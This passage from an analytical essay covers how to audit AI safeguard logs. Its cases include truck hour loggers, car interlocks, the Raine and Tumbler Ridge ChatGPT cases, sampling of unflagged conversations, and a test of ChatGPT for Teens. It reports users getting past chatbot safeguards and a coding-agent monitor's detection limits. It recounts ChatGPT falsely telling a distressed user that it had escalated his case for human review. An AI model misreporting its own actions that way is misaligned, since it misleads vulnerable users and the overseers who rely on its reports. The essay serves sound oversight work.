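A response can also change the behaviour recorded in the log without reducing the harm. Since 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation has required nearly all long-haul trucks to carry an electronic device that logs the driver's working hours. The devices replaced paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify. The department expected them to reduce driver fatigue and so prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

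Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller carriers, which had mostly waited to install the devices until the new rule required it, with a control group of eight large carriers. The large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them.

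The rule improved compliance with the limits on working hours. Hours violations fell by 43% among carriers with a single truck, according to a summary from the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers wrote that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced it strictly. Some of the extra fall may have come from carriers that installed the device only then, but the difference suggests that logging had more effect when drivers expected consequences.

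Over the same period, unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26% among the single-truck carriers. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that the increase in speeding suggests drivers were rushing to finish their loads in a fixed time. Many truckers earn more by covering more miles, so a strict limit on hours gives them a reason to drive faster.

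The finding on crashes is less certain than the one on hours because crashes are much rarer than violations. Eight large companies are also an imperfect comparison group for drivers who own one truck. If higher freight prices in 2018 led independent drivers to hurry, for example, the study could have wrongly attributed that to the device. Some earlier research had found fewer crashes among carriers that used such devices more, but those carriers had chosen to install them and may already have been safer.

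An auditor who saw only the hours logs would have reported a large and genuine improvement. Something similar could happen if a chatbot company began closing every conversation that mentioned self-harm. The number of flags would fall, but some users might continue on another chatbot with weaker safeguards or none.

### Two readings of the Raine log

The two sides in the Raine case largely accept the log but disagree about what should have followed from it. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the parents' complaint, which alleges that 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% confidence for self-harm and 23 above 90%. The complaint also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month their son died.

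The parents read these entries as a series of warnings that nobody acted on. Courthouse News quotes their claim that their son's decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". On this reading, more flags make the company's position worse, because each was another chance to step in.

OpenAI relies on different log entries, the more than 100 times ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help, as evidence that the safeguard kept working. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's position that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to the filing, he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

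Both OpenAI and the parents say the son got past ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI treats this as something he did despite its precautions. The parents allege that ChatGPT at first resisted some conversations and urged him to seek help, but that these obstacles were easy to bypass, which they regard as a product defect.

Bypass may explain why the chatbot answered messages that it should have refused, but it can't explain a lack of response to the 377 flags, because the classifier detected those messages despite any attempt to disguise them. The number of flags and the number of referrals don't show what OpenAI's systems and staff did after the classifier flagged the messages.

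OpenAI could fairly point out that 196 of the 377 messages scored 50% or less. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and intervening at every uncertain score would intrude on many people who were in no danger. But 20 uncertain flags in a week on a 16-year-old's account are a much stronger reason for review than one. Part of the rise in flags may reflect longer use, since he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, according to the complaint. That would make it harder to claim that his messages were becoming more dangerous, but it would hardly justify leaving the account unreviewed.

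The timing of the scores also matters, because a score stored during the conversation shows what the company could have acted on, while one calculated after a death shows only what the classifier could detect. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time. The complaint also alleges that a photograph their son uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, a reviewer who waited for high scores would have missed the photograph, and only the earlier flags could have prompted someone to look.

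OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model in the case. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from Digital Trends, reports the company's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement in what the chatbot writes, if it holds outside the tests, but the figures don't measure what the company does after a flag.

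### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that in June 2025 an automated system flagged a series of her ChatGPT conversations about weapons. OpenAI employees debated whether to alert Canadian police and decided not to. The company did close the account, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

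Here the safeguard engaged, the record reached people who could act on it, and they did. A log that recorded only whether action was taken would show the case as complete. But closing an account protects the product more than it protects people. It doesn't alert anyone who could visit the user, and the company can no longer monitor the user unless it can recognise them on a new account.

OpenAI said it did not go to the police because the messages did not indicate imminent planning, which was its threshold for doing so. Critics object that the company set this threshold itself, with little outside oversight. The family of a 12-year-old who was critically injured sued in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had specific knowledge that the shooter was planning an attack. British Columbia sued in September over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British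 Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly apologised for not alerting police (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

Nobody can tell from OpenAI's records whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already been to the shooter's address several times because of concerns about her mental health, and the attack still happened. But officers who knew about those visits and also learned of the conversations might have taken both more seriously.

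TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* quotes several experts with good arguments against referring every flagged user to the police. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns that biased monitoring tools could flag minority groups more often. People might also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect the police to hear about it.

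If a company's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten of these users are planning an attack, referring everyone to the police would include 9,990 people who are planning nothing. A stricter rule might cut the referrals to 500 and still include six of the ten, leaving four unreported. The company can defend either rule, but it needs to know roughly what each one misses, and it can learn that only by following up the cases it didn't refer.

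Outsiders haven't been able to examine how OpenAI made its decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company in February 2026 for information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply, and it ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

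### Counting referrals instead of flags

OpenAI has begun to publish the number of referrals it makes to law enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) covers a company post of 30 October, which gives that total but doesn't break it down by place or outcome or include a figure for any earlier quarter. The post links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. Even if both stories are accurate, the company chose them, and the results of the other 200 or so referrals are unknown.

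A count of referrals can rise for the same reasons as a count of activations, or because the company has become more willing to call the police since Tumbler Ridge. To judge the figure, a reader would need to know how many cases staff reviewed, what rule they applied, and what the police found.

Legal duties also affect such counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports between January and June 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. The monthly rate was roughly 300 times that of OpenAI's referrals to police in the third quarter. Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material, but The New Republic found no equivalent requirement for chatbot companies whose systems flag possible violence. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show how common the two harms are.

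OpenAI also plans some responses that need no human reviewer. When a conversation shows signs that a user is fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end it, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Automatic responses are fast, but each needs its own evidence that it works, because a user whose chat ends may calm down, start again in different words, or leave for another service. The post does not include the number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned. OpenAI says its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will include relevant data.

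### Flags that wait for a reviewer

When people have to read the flags, the response also depends on how many they can read. The chatbot in the earlier example had 5,000 flags in 1,000,000 conversations. If that is a month's total and the reviewers can read 4,000 a month, the backlog grows by 1,000 every month. After six months, 6,000 flagged conversations are waiting. A new flag will then wait about six weeks for review, which may be too late to help a person in crisis.

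Reading the highest scores first is sensible, but messages with lower scores then wait much longer. Reviewers who had time only for scores above 90% would have seen 23 of the 377 flagged messages in the Raine complaint. They might never reach a user with dozens of middling scores unless the system also added up flags by account.

A backlog of unread flags can make a company's published review times misleadingly short. Say a company receives 1,000 flags in a month, and its reviewers read 700 of them after an average of two days. The company could truthfully report an average review time of two days, because the 300 unread flags don't have a review time yet. An auditor should ask how many flags are still open and how long the oldest has waited.

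The unread flags also affect the response rate. If the reviewers decide that 140 of the 700 flags they read need action and the company acts on 105, it can report acting on 75% of serious cases. If the 300 unread flags include serious cases at the same rate, there are 60 more, and the true figure is 105 out of 200, or 52.5%. In the worst case, all 300 are serious and the company has acted on 24%.

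### What a record of the response needs

To calculate these figures, an auditor has to follow each case from the flag to whatever happened afterwards. A list of activations isn't enough for this, so each flag should have a case number that links it to later entries.

| Entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time of the flag, with the score and the account | How many people the flags concern, and whether a user's flags are becoming more frequent |
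| Time of review | How long flags wait, and how many nobody has read |
| Decision, with the reason and the rule applied | How often reviewers see a serious risk, and whether they treat similar cases alike |
| Action and its time, with confirmation of delivery | How many serious cases led to action, and how quickly |
| Later contact with the user or the people told | Whether flags continued, the user returned on another account, or anyone reached the person |

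The log should include decisions to do nothing. Without them, a conversation that a reviewer read and judged harmless looks the same as one that nobody opened. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are about the decision not to call the police.

A company can decide to send an alert and still not reach anybody, so it matters whether delivery is confirmed. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes tests in which only a handful of alerts reached the parents' accounts after long conversations about suicide and other dangers. OpenAI disputes the tests' accuracy.

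These entries should come from the systems and people that carry out the response, never from the chatbot's own account. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions about saving the world. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. But ChatGPT could not start a human review, as Futurism also reported. An auditor who searched the transcripts for "escalate" would have counted a response that never took place.

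Even a complete record of responses won't show on its own whether they reduced harm. In the example above, suppose 40 of the 105 users whose cases led to action are flagged again within a month (38%), compared with 10 of the 35 users in serious cases where the company did nothing (29%). The reviewers probably acted on the most worrying cases, whose users were already more likely to be flagged again, so the higher rate doesn't show that acting made things worse.

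One way round this is to compare users who are nearly alike. If reviewers read only conversations that score above 0.90, users at 0.91 and 0.89 probably differ very little apart from the review, so a clear difference in their later outcomes is likely due to the response. A company could also randomise, as the Maryland researchers did. Every flagged user would get the usual response, and a random half would also get a faster review with a follow-up. Later flags would be a poor measure of the result, because users may have moved to another chatbot or learned to avoid the classifier, so the company would also need to find out, with users' consent, how they were doing.

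## Checking the log against independent evidence

An auditor can't tell from a log alone how many opportunities the safeguard missed, because a missed opportunity leaves either no entry or one that looks normal. To estimate the coverage or the detection rate, the auditor needs a second source of evidence. That source can be incomplete, but it has to fail for different reasons than the log does.

Ana drove home drunk in her sister's car, and Ben drove home drunk after a sober friend blew into his interlock. A second breath sensor in each of their own cars wouldn't catch either of them, because it would record nothing for Ana and another pass for Ben. A camera in each of those cars could show that Ben's friend gave the breath sample, but it would miss Ana because she drove a different car. A police checkpoint could catch either of them, since the officer tests whoever is driving, in whatever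 car. The checkpoint would miss most drunk trips, but for reasons that have little to do with the interlock, such as which road the driver took.

### Seat-belt interlocks and roadside observers

In the 1970s, American cars briefly had a different kind of interlock. From 15 August 1973, NHTSA required 1974-model cars not to start until the driver had sat down and then either latched the seat belt or pulled it out more than four inches. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that this was meant to stop drivers from leaving the belt permanently fastened behind them or tying a knot in it, two popular tricks in earlier cars, which had only a warning light and buzzer.

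If these interlocks had kept a log, it would have recorded almost every start as a success, including starts by drivers who had found a new way to bypass the interlock. But anyone at the kerb could see whether a driver was wearing a belt. *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (Robertson, 1975) reports observations from 138 sites in and around six American cities. In the 1974 cars, which had the interlock, 59% of drivers wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in the 1973 cars, which had the light and buzzer. The other 41% of drivers in the 1974 cars wore no belt, although those cars were designed not to start without one.

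If buyers of the 1974 cars had behaved like owners of the 1973 ones, 72 in every 100 would have gone without a belt. In fact 41 did, so the interlock got 31 of those 72 to wear one, or 43%. This may overstate its effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece lap and shoulder belt, which could have persuaded some people by itself.

The 41% differs slightly from the share of drivers who had defeated the device, because some interlocks had broken and some drivers may have buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled, despite the warning that followed. Separating these cases required asking the drivers.

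Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, collected independent evidence on interlock use for NHTSA. Observers at intersections in 19 metropolitan areas recorded who was wearing a belt in stopped cars, along with each car's licence number. State records confirmed the model years, and interviewers then telephoned a sample of the owners. Of the drivers they reached, 33% said the interlock on their car had been defeated, and another 13% said they got round it at least some of the time. About one in five reported a malfunction, and half of those were still driving with it unrepaired.

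During the same study, observers saw 33% of drivers in 1974 cars without any belt. If 46% had defeated or got round the interlock, some of them must have been wearing a belt anyway, at least on some trips. A survey of disabled devices would therefore overstate the number of unprotected drivers, and a count of unbelted drivers would understate the number of disabled devices. An auditor has to decide whether to measure disabled devices or unprotected people before choosing the second source.

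The observers went back every month. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front passengers in the 1974 cars wore both the lap and shoulder belt, but by October only 41% did. Over the same months the figure for 1973 cars stayed between 3% and 6%, so a general change in attitudes to seat belts probably doesn't explain the drop. Westefeld and Phillips thought that the devices malfunctioned more as the cars aged, and that drivers who disliked the belt learned how to defeat the interlock, partly from other people. Someone who checked only in February would have greatly overestimated how well the interlock worked by autumn.

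NHTSA's main test before the rule took effect had been even more misleading. It compared rental cars and found belts in use on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with a buzzer and light, and 23% with neither. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that the buzzer made no significant difference in people's own cars. The Transportation Research Board attributes the discrepancy partly to people being less likely to disable a device in a rental car. Testing a safeguard on users who have little time or reason to defeat it will be misleading in the same way.

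Roadside observation also has errors. Observers sometimes mistook a 1973 car for a 1974 one, which slightly lowered the measured rate of belt use. In October, 39% of people in the cars they recorded as 1974 models wore both belts, compared with 41% in those confirmed by a licence check against state records. The observers worked only in daylight, so the figures don't cover night driving.

Asking drivers worked surprisingly well. In the telephone interviews, 51% said they usually wore both belts and 35% said they wore neither, almost exactly what the observers saw. Drivers had little reason to lie, because no state yet required them to wear a belt. People under a court order have much more reason to lie, and so does a chatbot user whom a researcher asks about getting past a safeguard.

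Congress soon barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock. In *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, Robertson reported that about two-thirds of drivers in 1974 and 1975 models were by then not wearing a belt, even though many of those cars had come with the interlock.

### Warnings that drivers switch off

With modern driver-assistance systems, a researcher can check a log's coverage by looking at whether the system is switched on. A lane-departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane, but in many cars the driver can turn it off. The car then has no warnings to log, however badly the driver steers.

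IIHS researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. Automotive Fleet reported on 184 Hondas at two Virginia dealerships that had both lane-departure warning and forward-collision warning. Owners had switched off the lane warning in two-thirds of the cars and the collision warning in just one. Because each car had both systems, the difference can't come from some owners being more careful than others. Many drivers apparently found the lane warnings annoying. With only one car in 184, the true share with collision warning off could be as high as 3%, which is still far below two-thirds.

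IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that researchers later checked nearly 2,400 vehicles of various makes in the Washington, D.C., area and found lane-departure systems on in 87% of them, up from 51% in an earlier study. IIHS credits carmakers with making the systems less annoying. If drivers drifted out of their lanes just as often in both periods, that change alone would increase the number of warnings by about 70%. A reader who saw only the warnings could easily conclude that driving had become worse.

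A dealership check doesn't cover owners who use an independent garage, and a system that is switched on may still fail to detect anything. Crash recorders can provide some of the missing evidence. In *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt describe newer Hondas that record the status of these systems in a crash. NHTSA separates cars in which a system was on from those in which it also engaged during the five seconds before the crash, which can't be determined by inspecting a parked car.

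Crash records have the opposite weakness, because they leave out every crash a warning prevented. Suppose a system is on in 87% of cars at dealerships but in 70% of cars that crash. The warnings might prevent crashes, or reckless drivers might be more likely to switch them off. An auditor would need more evidence to tell which, but would know not to treat either figure as the rate for all drivers.

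### What blood and hair samples add to the interlock log

Alcohol interlock users get locked out less often as the months pass. This may be because they are drinking less, but the log can't confirm it, since it covers only breath tests in one car. Chemical traces of alcohol in the body provide independent evidence, because drinking leaves them whether the person drives that car, drives another or stays at home.

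Marques and other researchers used these traces, called biomarkers, to study 300 convicted drivers in a Canadian interlock programme. According to Voas, they collected blood, hair and urine when each driver joined and again when the interlock came off. They measured six biomarkers, which together reflect drinking over periods from days to several months. The drivers had learned to avoid lockouts, but their total alcohol consumption had not changed.

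One of the biomarkers, phosphatidylethanol (PEth), forms in the blood after drinking. *Biomolecules and Biomarkers Used in Diagnosis of Alcohol Drinking*, a review, reports that interlock users at high risk of failed breath tests had more than twice as much PEth on average as those at low risk. The log therefore carries some information about drinking, but PEth also showed recent drinking in people who had failed no breath tests.

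Like the interlock, the biomarker test has a threshold. The more sensitive of two laboratory methods found PEth in 88.5% of the blood samples, and the less sensitive one found it in 71.2%. An auditor who used only the second method would have missed evidence of drinking that the first detected in about one in six samples.

The biomarkers can't show why lockouts fell. Drivers may have learned not to drive after drinking, but the results would look the same if they had taken another car, as Ana did, or had someone else blow, as Ben did.

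The fairly steady number of engine starts rules out most drivers having abandoned the interlock car, but it is weak evidence about whether they made a few trips a month in another car. Taylor and colleagues' figures imply that a driver starts the car about 104 times a month. Someone who used to drive drunk three times a month, and now borrows a car for those evenings, would start the interlock car perhaps six fewer times. A holiday or a busy week at work could easily hide that 6% fall.

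If a sober friend takes the breath test, the number of starts doesn't change. Voas considers this a lesser problem than switching cars and writes that the device's protections detect or defeat most such attempts. That may be true, but the evidence for it can't include attempts that nobody detected.

Interlock companies also check the odometer at service visits and flag low mileage. This check has the same weakness as counting starts, and Voas says it is unclear what anyone does with the reports. A better check would use the times in the log. If a driver no longer started the car late on Friday and Saturday nights but used it normally during the week, the auditor would know which trips had disappeared, but not what had replaced them. Courts can also require a driver to take interlock breath tests on days when the car stays parked, which provides some evidence about people who may be driving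 another car.

Interviews give more direct evidence on how drivers adapted. Newswise's *Ignition interlock devices help reduce DUI in short term* describes a study in which Voas and other researchers interviewed 153 convicted drivers in upstate New York around the time of installation, while the interlock was on the car, and after its removal. While they had the device, the drivers drank only modestly less, but they drove after drinking 58% less often than in the months just before installation. The researchers asked about any driving within two hours of drinking, so the answers could include trips that no interlock had recorded. If people had simply made their drunk trips in other cars, and had answered honestly, how often they reported driving after drinking should have stayed about the same.

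Convicted drivers have reasons to understate how often they drive after drinking, and the sample was small. But arrest records support the same conclusion. Voas's figure of about a 64% drop in reoffending also counts arrests in other cars, so the drop would be hard to explain if most drivers had only switched vehicles. The evidence suggests that most interlock users learned not to drive after drinking, while a minority kept driving drunk in cars without the device.

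The New York interviews also show that participants changed their behavior before the log began. In the three or four months between arrest and installation of the interlock, they halved their drinking and cut their driving after drinking by 82%. An evaluation that compared their behavior before arrest with their behavior on the interlock would attribute these earlier changes to the device.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping records

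If a log and a second source both list individual incidents, an auditor can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents neither one contains. Statisticians call this *capture–recapture*, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has marks. The estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ is the number of incidents in the log, n₂ is the number in the second source, and m is the number in both.

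Suppose a chatbot company's log contains 400 incidents in which a user was in serious danger. A crisis service independently recorded 100 incidents among the same company's users over the same period, and 40 of them are also in the log. If the crisis service's cases are typical, the log includes 40% of all incidents, and the total is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. The two records together contain 460 different incidents, so about 540 are in neither. Because the overlap is only 40 incidents, the true total could reasonably be anywhere from about 800 to 1,300 due to chance alone.

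The calculation assumes that appearing in one record makes an incident no more or less likely to appear in the other. This assumption is doubtful when users can bypass safeguards. A person who hides a suicidal plan from a chatbot may also avoid calling a crisis service, which would leave the incident out of both records.

Here is how this affects the estimate when the log still has 400 incidents and the crisis service still has 100.

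| How the two records are related | Overlap | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half the incidents involve users who are less likely to appear in either record | 64 | 625 | 1,000 |
| Half the incidents involve users who never appear in either record | 40 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| An incident in the log is half as likely to reach the crisis service | 25 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

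In an example for the second row, 500 incidents involve people who speak openly and 500 involve people who hide their intentions. The log includes 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, while the crisis service's records include 18% and 2%. Both sources include 63 incidents from the first group and one from the second. The auditor would conclude that the log contains 64% of incidents (400 of an estimated 625), when it contains 40% (400 of 1,000).

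The third row is worse because an auditor cannot detect the mistake from the two records. The counts are still 400, 100 and 40, but they now come from 2,000 incidents instead of 1,000, so the log contains only 20% of the total. When the most likely error is that the same people evade both sources, an auditor should present the estimate as a minimum.

In the last row, the error goes the other way. If ChatGPT or another chatbot flags a conversation and a reviewer gets help to the user, that user may never need the crisis service. This reduces the overlap between the two records and makes the log look less complete than it is. Matching interlock lockouts with arrests for drunk driving would be an extreme case. A driver whom the device stopped can't be arrested for that trip, so the two records would hardly overlap, and the formula would give a total that is far too high. The second source has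 to be able to record an incident whether or not the safeguard engaged.

Clerical errors can distort the estimate as much. If the auditor misses 8 of the 40 matches because the records use different names or dates, the estimate rises to 1,250. If 100 of the log's 400 entries are false alarms that match nothing, the correct estimate is 300 × 100 ÷ 40, or 750.

The two records also have to be based on the same definition of an incident. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives and called it unfair, while its developer defended it using a different definition of fairness. Both sides were analysing the same system, so more data would not have settled the argument. In the chatbot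 example, if the company counted every mention of suicide and the crisis service counted only people in immediate danger, a total based on both records would be meaningless.

OpenAI reported that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which works like a small capture–recapture test. In the formula, m equals n₂, so the estimated total equals the number of cases the monitor flagged, which would mean it missed nothing. This evidence is stronger the more cases employees reported. If employees reported five cases, a monitor that detects only 55% of misbehaviour would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all five. With 30 reports, the same reasoning would put the detection rate at 90% or more. But employees probably notice the most conspicuous misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to detect, so the rate for subtle cases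 could be much lower.

### Reading the conversations that nobody flagged

A company can look for missed opportunities directly by having experts read a random sample of conversations that its classifier did not flag. The sample has to be random because user complaints and other convenient selections will over-represent failures that someone has already noticed. Flagged sessions, such as those Anthropic graded, cannot be used for this check.

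The difficulty is that most unflagged conversations are harmless. This is roughly how many an expert would have to read.

| Share of unflagged conversations that are dangerous | To have a 95% chance of finding at least one | To estimate the share to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

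The first column of sample sizes is three divided by the share. The second is the sample size needed to get about 96 dangerous conversations, because a count of 96 has a margin of error of about 20%.

In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations and missed about 2,007 dangerous ones, or roughly 1 in 500 of the conversations it didn't flag. Reviewers would need to read about 1,500 unflagged conversations to have a good chance of finding a dangerous one, and about 48,000 to estimate the number missed to within 20%. Reading 48,000 at five minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work. The company could then estimate the classifier's detection rate at between about 56% and 65%, which is precise enough to be useful. A large AI company could afford this for common harms, but probably not for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

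Even if reviewers find no dangerous conversations in a sample of unflagged ones, the classifier may have missed many. If they read 3,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and all were harmless, the rest could still include about 1,000 dangerous ones. With 3,010 correct flags, the company could claim that its classifier detects at least 75% of dangerous conversations, but not that it catches nearly all of them.

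If the company stores the classifier's scores, reviewers can read more of the conversations that scored close to the threshold. If 10,000 of these conversations contain 1,200 of the missed cases, reviewers who read 800 of them should find about 96 missed cases. This is an efficient way to find plainly worded messages that the classifier narrowly missed, but disguised messages may have very low scores. An auditor interested in bypass most needs to search the remaining 985,000 conversations, where the other 807 missed cases would make up about 1 in 1,200.

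Experts make mistakes too, and even a few matter when harm is rare. If an expert wrongly marks one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as dangerous, a sample of 48,000 will produce about 48 false findings alongside the 96 or so real ones. The company would then estimate that its classifier had missed about 3,000 conversations instead of 2,007. A second expert can check every conversation the first marks as dangerous, which adds little work because so few are marked. But neither expert will recognise a request that a user has disguised well enough to look harmless to a person.

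A company could cut the cost by having another AI model read the unflagged conversations. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit that model. If the company trained both models on the same labelled examples, they are likely to miss the same disguised requests, and their agreement would be poor evidence that either is right. People would have to check the second model on a sample of conversations that both models had judged harmless. Evaluators who pose as users can write their own test cases instead of searching for rare real ones, but they can't learn from those tests how often real users get past the safeguard.

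### Evidence from outside the company

Even a perfect review of a company's conversations can't show what users did elsewhere. Vadlamani and colleagues write that no single auditor has complete visibility into a complex AI system. A company's staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users may see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

Researchers can get round this by asking people to donate their chat histories, ideally from every chatbot they use. Suppose 500 people do so, and their histories contain 200 refusals of dangerous requests by one company's chatbot. If in 50 of those cases the same person made the request to another company's chatbot within an hour and got an answer, a quarter of the refusals changed only where the user got the information, but the first company's log would count all 200 as successful.

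Donated histories can also test detection if the donors let the company match the histories with its log. If experts find 60 dangerous conversations in the histories and the company's classifier flagged 24 of them, the classifier's detection rate for this group is 40%. The experts must judge the conversations without knowing which ones the company flagged, or the flags may influence their judgments.

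A study of donated conversations will probably underestimate deliberate bypass, because people who use a chatbot for something illegal are unlikely to hand over the evidence, and others may delete their most private conversations before donating. It could work well for harms that users don't try to hide. Steven Adler's analysis of Allan Brooks's conversations, which involved delusions, is one example, but it covers a single user and so can't show how common such delusions are.

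Incident reports and court records are compiled after a harm has occurred, so they can reveal failures that the safeguard did not flag. NHTSA's investigators similarly learned of failed camera warnings from crashes. In the Raine case, a search of the flagged messages would not have turned up the photograph that allegedly scored 0%.

These records can prove that a safeguard failed, but they are poor evidence of how often safeguards fail. A case usually gets into them only if the harm was serious, someone connected it with a chatbot, and that person had the means to report it or sue. The parties also choose which messages to quote. An auditor can still use each case as a lead by working out what kind of message the safeguard missed and looking for similar ones in a random sample of the company's conversations.

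## Test accounts and planted test cases

Experts who read unflagged conversations spend most of their time on harmless ones. An evaluator can avoid this by creating dangerous conversations and checking whether the safeguard engages. Outsiders can do this by behaving like users through a *test account*. The operator can insert a *planted test case*, a known harmful or mock-harmful input, into live operation. Anthropic did this when it replaced one approval prompt in each paid tester's session with a dangerous command.

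With either method, the evaluator knows the number of opportunities, which a log doesn't record. If an operator plants 200 messages that a safeguard should block and the safeguard blocks 150, the detection rate for those messages is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. In the earlier example, reviewers had to read 48,000 unflagged conversations to get a similarly precise figure. But the 75% applies to real users only if they write messages like the planted ones.

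### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, classifiers and interface features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of suicide risk, self-harm or disordered eating. Staff review flagged content first, and OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of the message, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

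The alerts were slow in earlier tests. When Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested them in November 2025, the alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes never came. A father whose story appeared in LiFO's *ChatGPT* also waited 24 hours for one in the week the parental controls came out. The Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found weak age checks and delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). None of these tests shows how the current product performs.

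In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, published a much larger test in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers posing as teenagers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch (13 July to 17 August) and half after it (25 August to 28 September). They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both periods.

The institute wrote 390 prompts for the mental-health part of the test. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so the number of prompts that needed one did not depend on how ChatGPT answered. These are the results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

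| What the response did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's main finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% figure. That is well below the 95% the institute requires for the most severe harms, but only three points lower than before the launch. The three-point drop is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance.

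The overall percentages also depend on the mix of topics. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. A test with more prompts about substance use and fewer about depression could have shown an overall improvement in the same chatbot.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

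The tests also produced false alarms. The experts judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A company's published count of referrals could include these 27 without any sign that they were unnecessary.

The homework tests show that a safeguard can activate without having any effect. OpenAI had announced reminders that would steer students who asked for a finished assignment towards Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. With Study mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of the runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs. Before the launch, it had done so about 80% of the time. A log of reminders would show that the safeguard activated often, but not that ChatGPT was completing homework more often than before.

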